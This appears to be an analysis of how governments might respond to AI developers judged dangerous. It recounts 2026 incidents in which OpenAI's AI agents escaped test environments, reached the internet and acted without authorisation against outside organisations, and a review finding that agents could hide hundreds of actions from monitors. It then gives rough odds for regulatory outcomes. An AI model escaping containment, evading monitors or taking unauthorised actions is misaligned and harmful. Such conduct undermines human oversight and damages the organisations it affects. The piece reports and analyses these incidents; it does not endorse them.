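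OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found several previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed them. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

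No official ordered these pauses or had to approve the restart. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

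Officials mostly asked questions. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its records of the breach and wrote that the company might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, accuses the company of having "released" a model without proper safeguards, which is misleading because the attack came from an internal test. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called OpenAI's decisions "reckless" and opened an inquiry in September, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

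The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents, but it had found no violation and imposed no penalty. Experts doubt that the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, since it generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the law can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the European market.

California went further. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued on 16 November, also accusing OpenAI of stonewalling. Bonta claims that the company's conduct is a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them. The demand for profits may bring in little, because OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. The amount will depend on whether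 the court looks at particular products or at the whole company.

Bonta sued OpenAI even though California had a strong financial interest in the company's survival. He asked the court to order new practices, not to close the company. If he wins, the court will have forced a restructuring in the broad sense. OpenAI could also settle and accept an outside monitor, as GM did over its ignition switch. If the case moved at the same pace as GM's, that settlement would come in February 2028.

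The federal executive branch was much more relaxed. It negotiated a voluntary accord with the companies, and Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI because the United States was competing with China. He did not formally judge OpenAI dangerous, so its case does not quite meet the claim's condition. His administration did call Anthropic a national security risk, and in response restricted two models and cut off contracts.

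### How likely is each outcome?

The odds below are for a case in which, before 2029, the US government publicly judges a leading AI developer to be a serious threat. They are rough judgements, because no government has yet resolved such a case.

| Strongest measure the firm faces | Odds | What would raise them |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on its products, its own repairs and light supervision | 65% | Outside evaluators confirm that the repairs work |
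| A court, settlement or law that imposes new ways of working | 25% | California wins its case or gets a strict settlement |
| New leaders or owners | 8% | Investors stop paying, or the firm needs permission for a sale |
| Closure | 2% | A disaster that the firm cannot prevent from happening again |

Restructuring is likelier than closure, by 8 to 2 if it means only new leaders or owners and by 33 to 2 if it also includes new ways of working. The 8-to-2 comparison is less certain, since a single disaster or court ruling could change either number. The much larger figure for limits and light supervision is more certain, because governments chose that response almost every time in 2026.

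A need for federal money would change these odds the most. If private investors abandoned a dangerous firm and it asked for a federal loan, the chance of new leaders or owners might rise from 8 percent to one in three or more. The government would then have the power it had over GM, and would find it hard to explain to voters why the old managers should stay. A firm's stock market listing would be worth watching, since a failed one could leave it without the cash for its next models.

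Whether a disaster led to restructuring or shutdown would depend on its cause. If investigators found that managers had ignored warnings, replacing them would be the obvious response. If the model kept escaping from every test environment, new managers could not promise to control it, and officials would have more reason to stop the work altogether. OpenAI reported in the autumn that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable, which makes the second finding more plausible than it was in 2025.

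Congress could also change the odds. Democrats won control of it in November and take over in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until his term ends two years later. A law that let officials block individual models would probably make both restructuring and closure less common, because the government could stop a dangerous model and leave the company alone. A law like Sanders's would make it much easier to replace a company's leaders, because the public fund could vote to do so.
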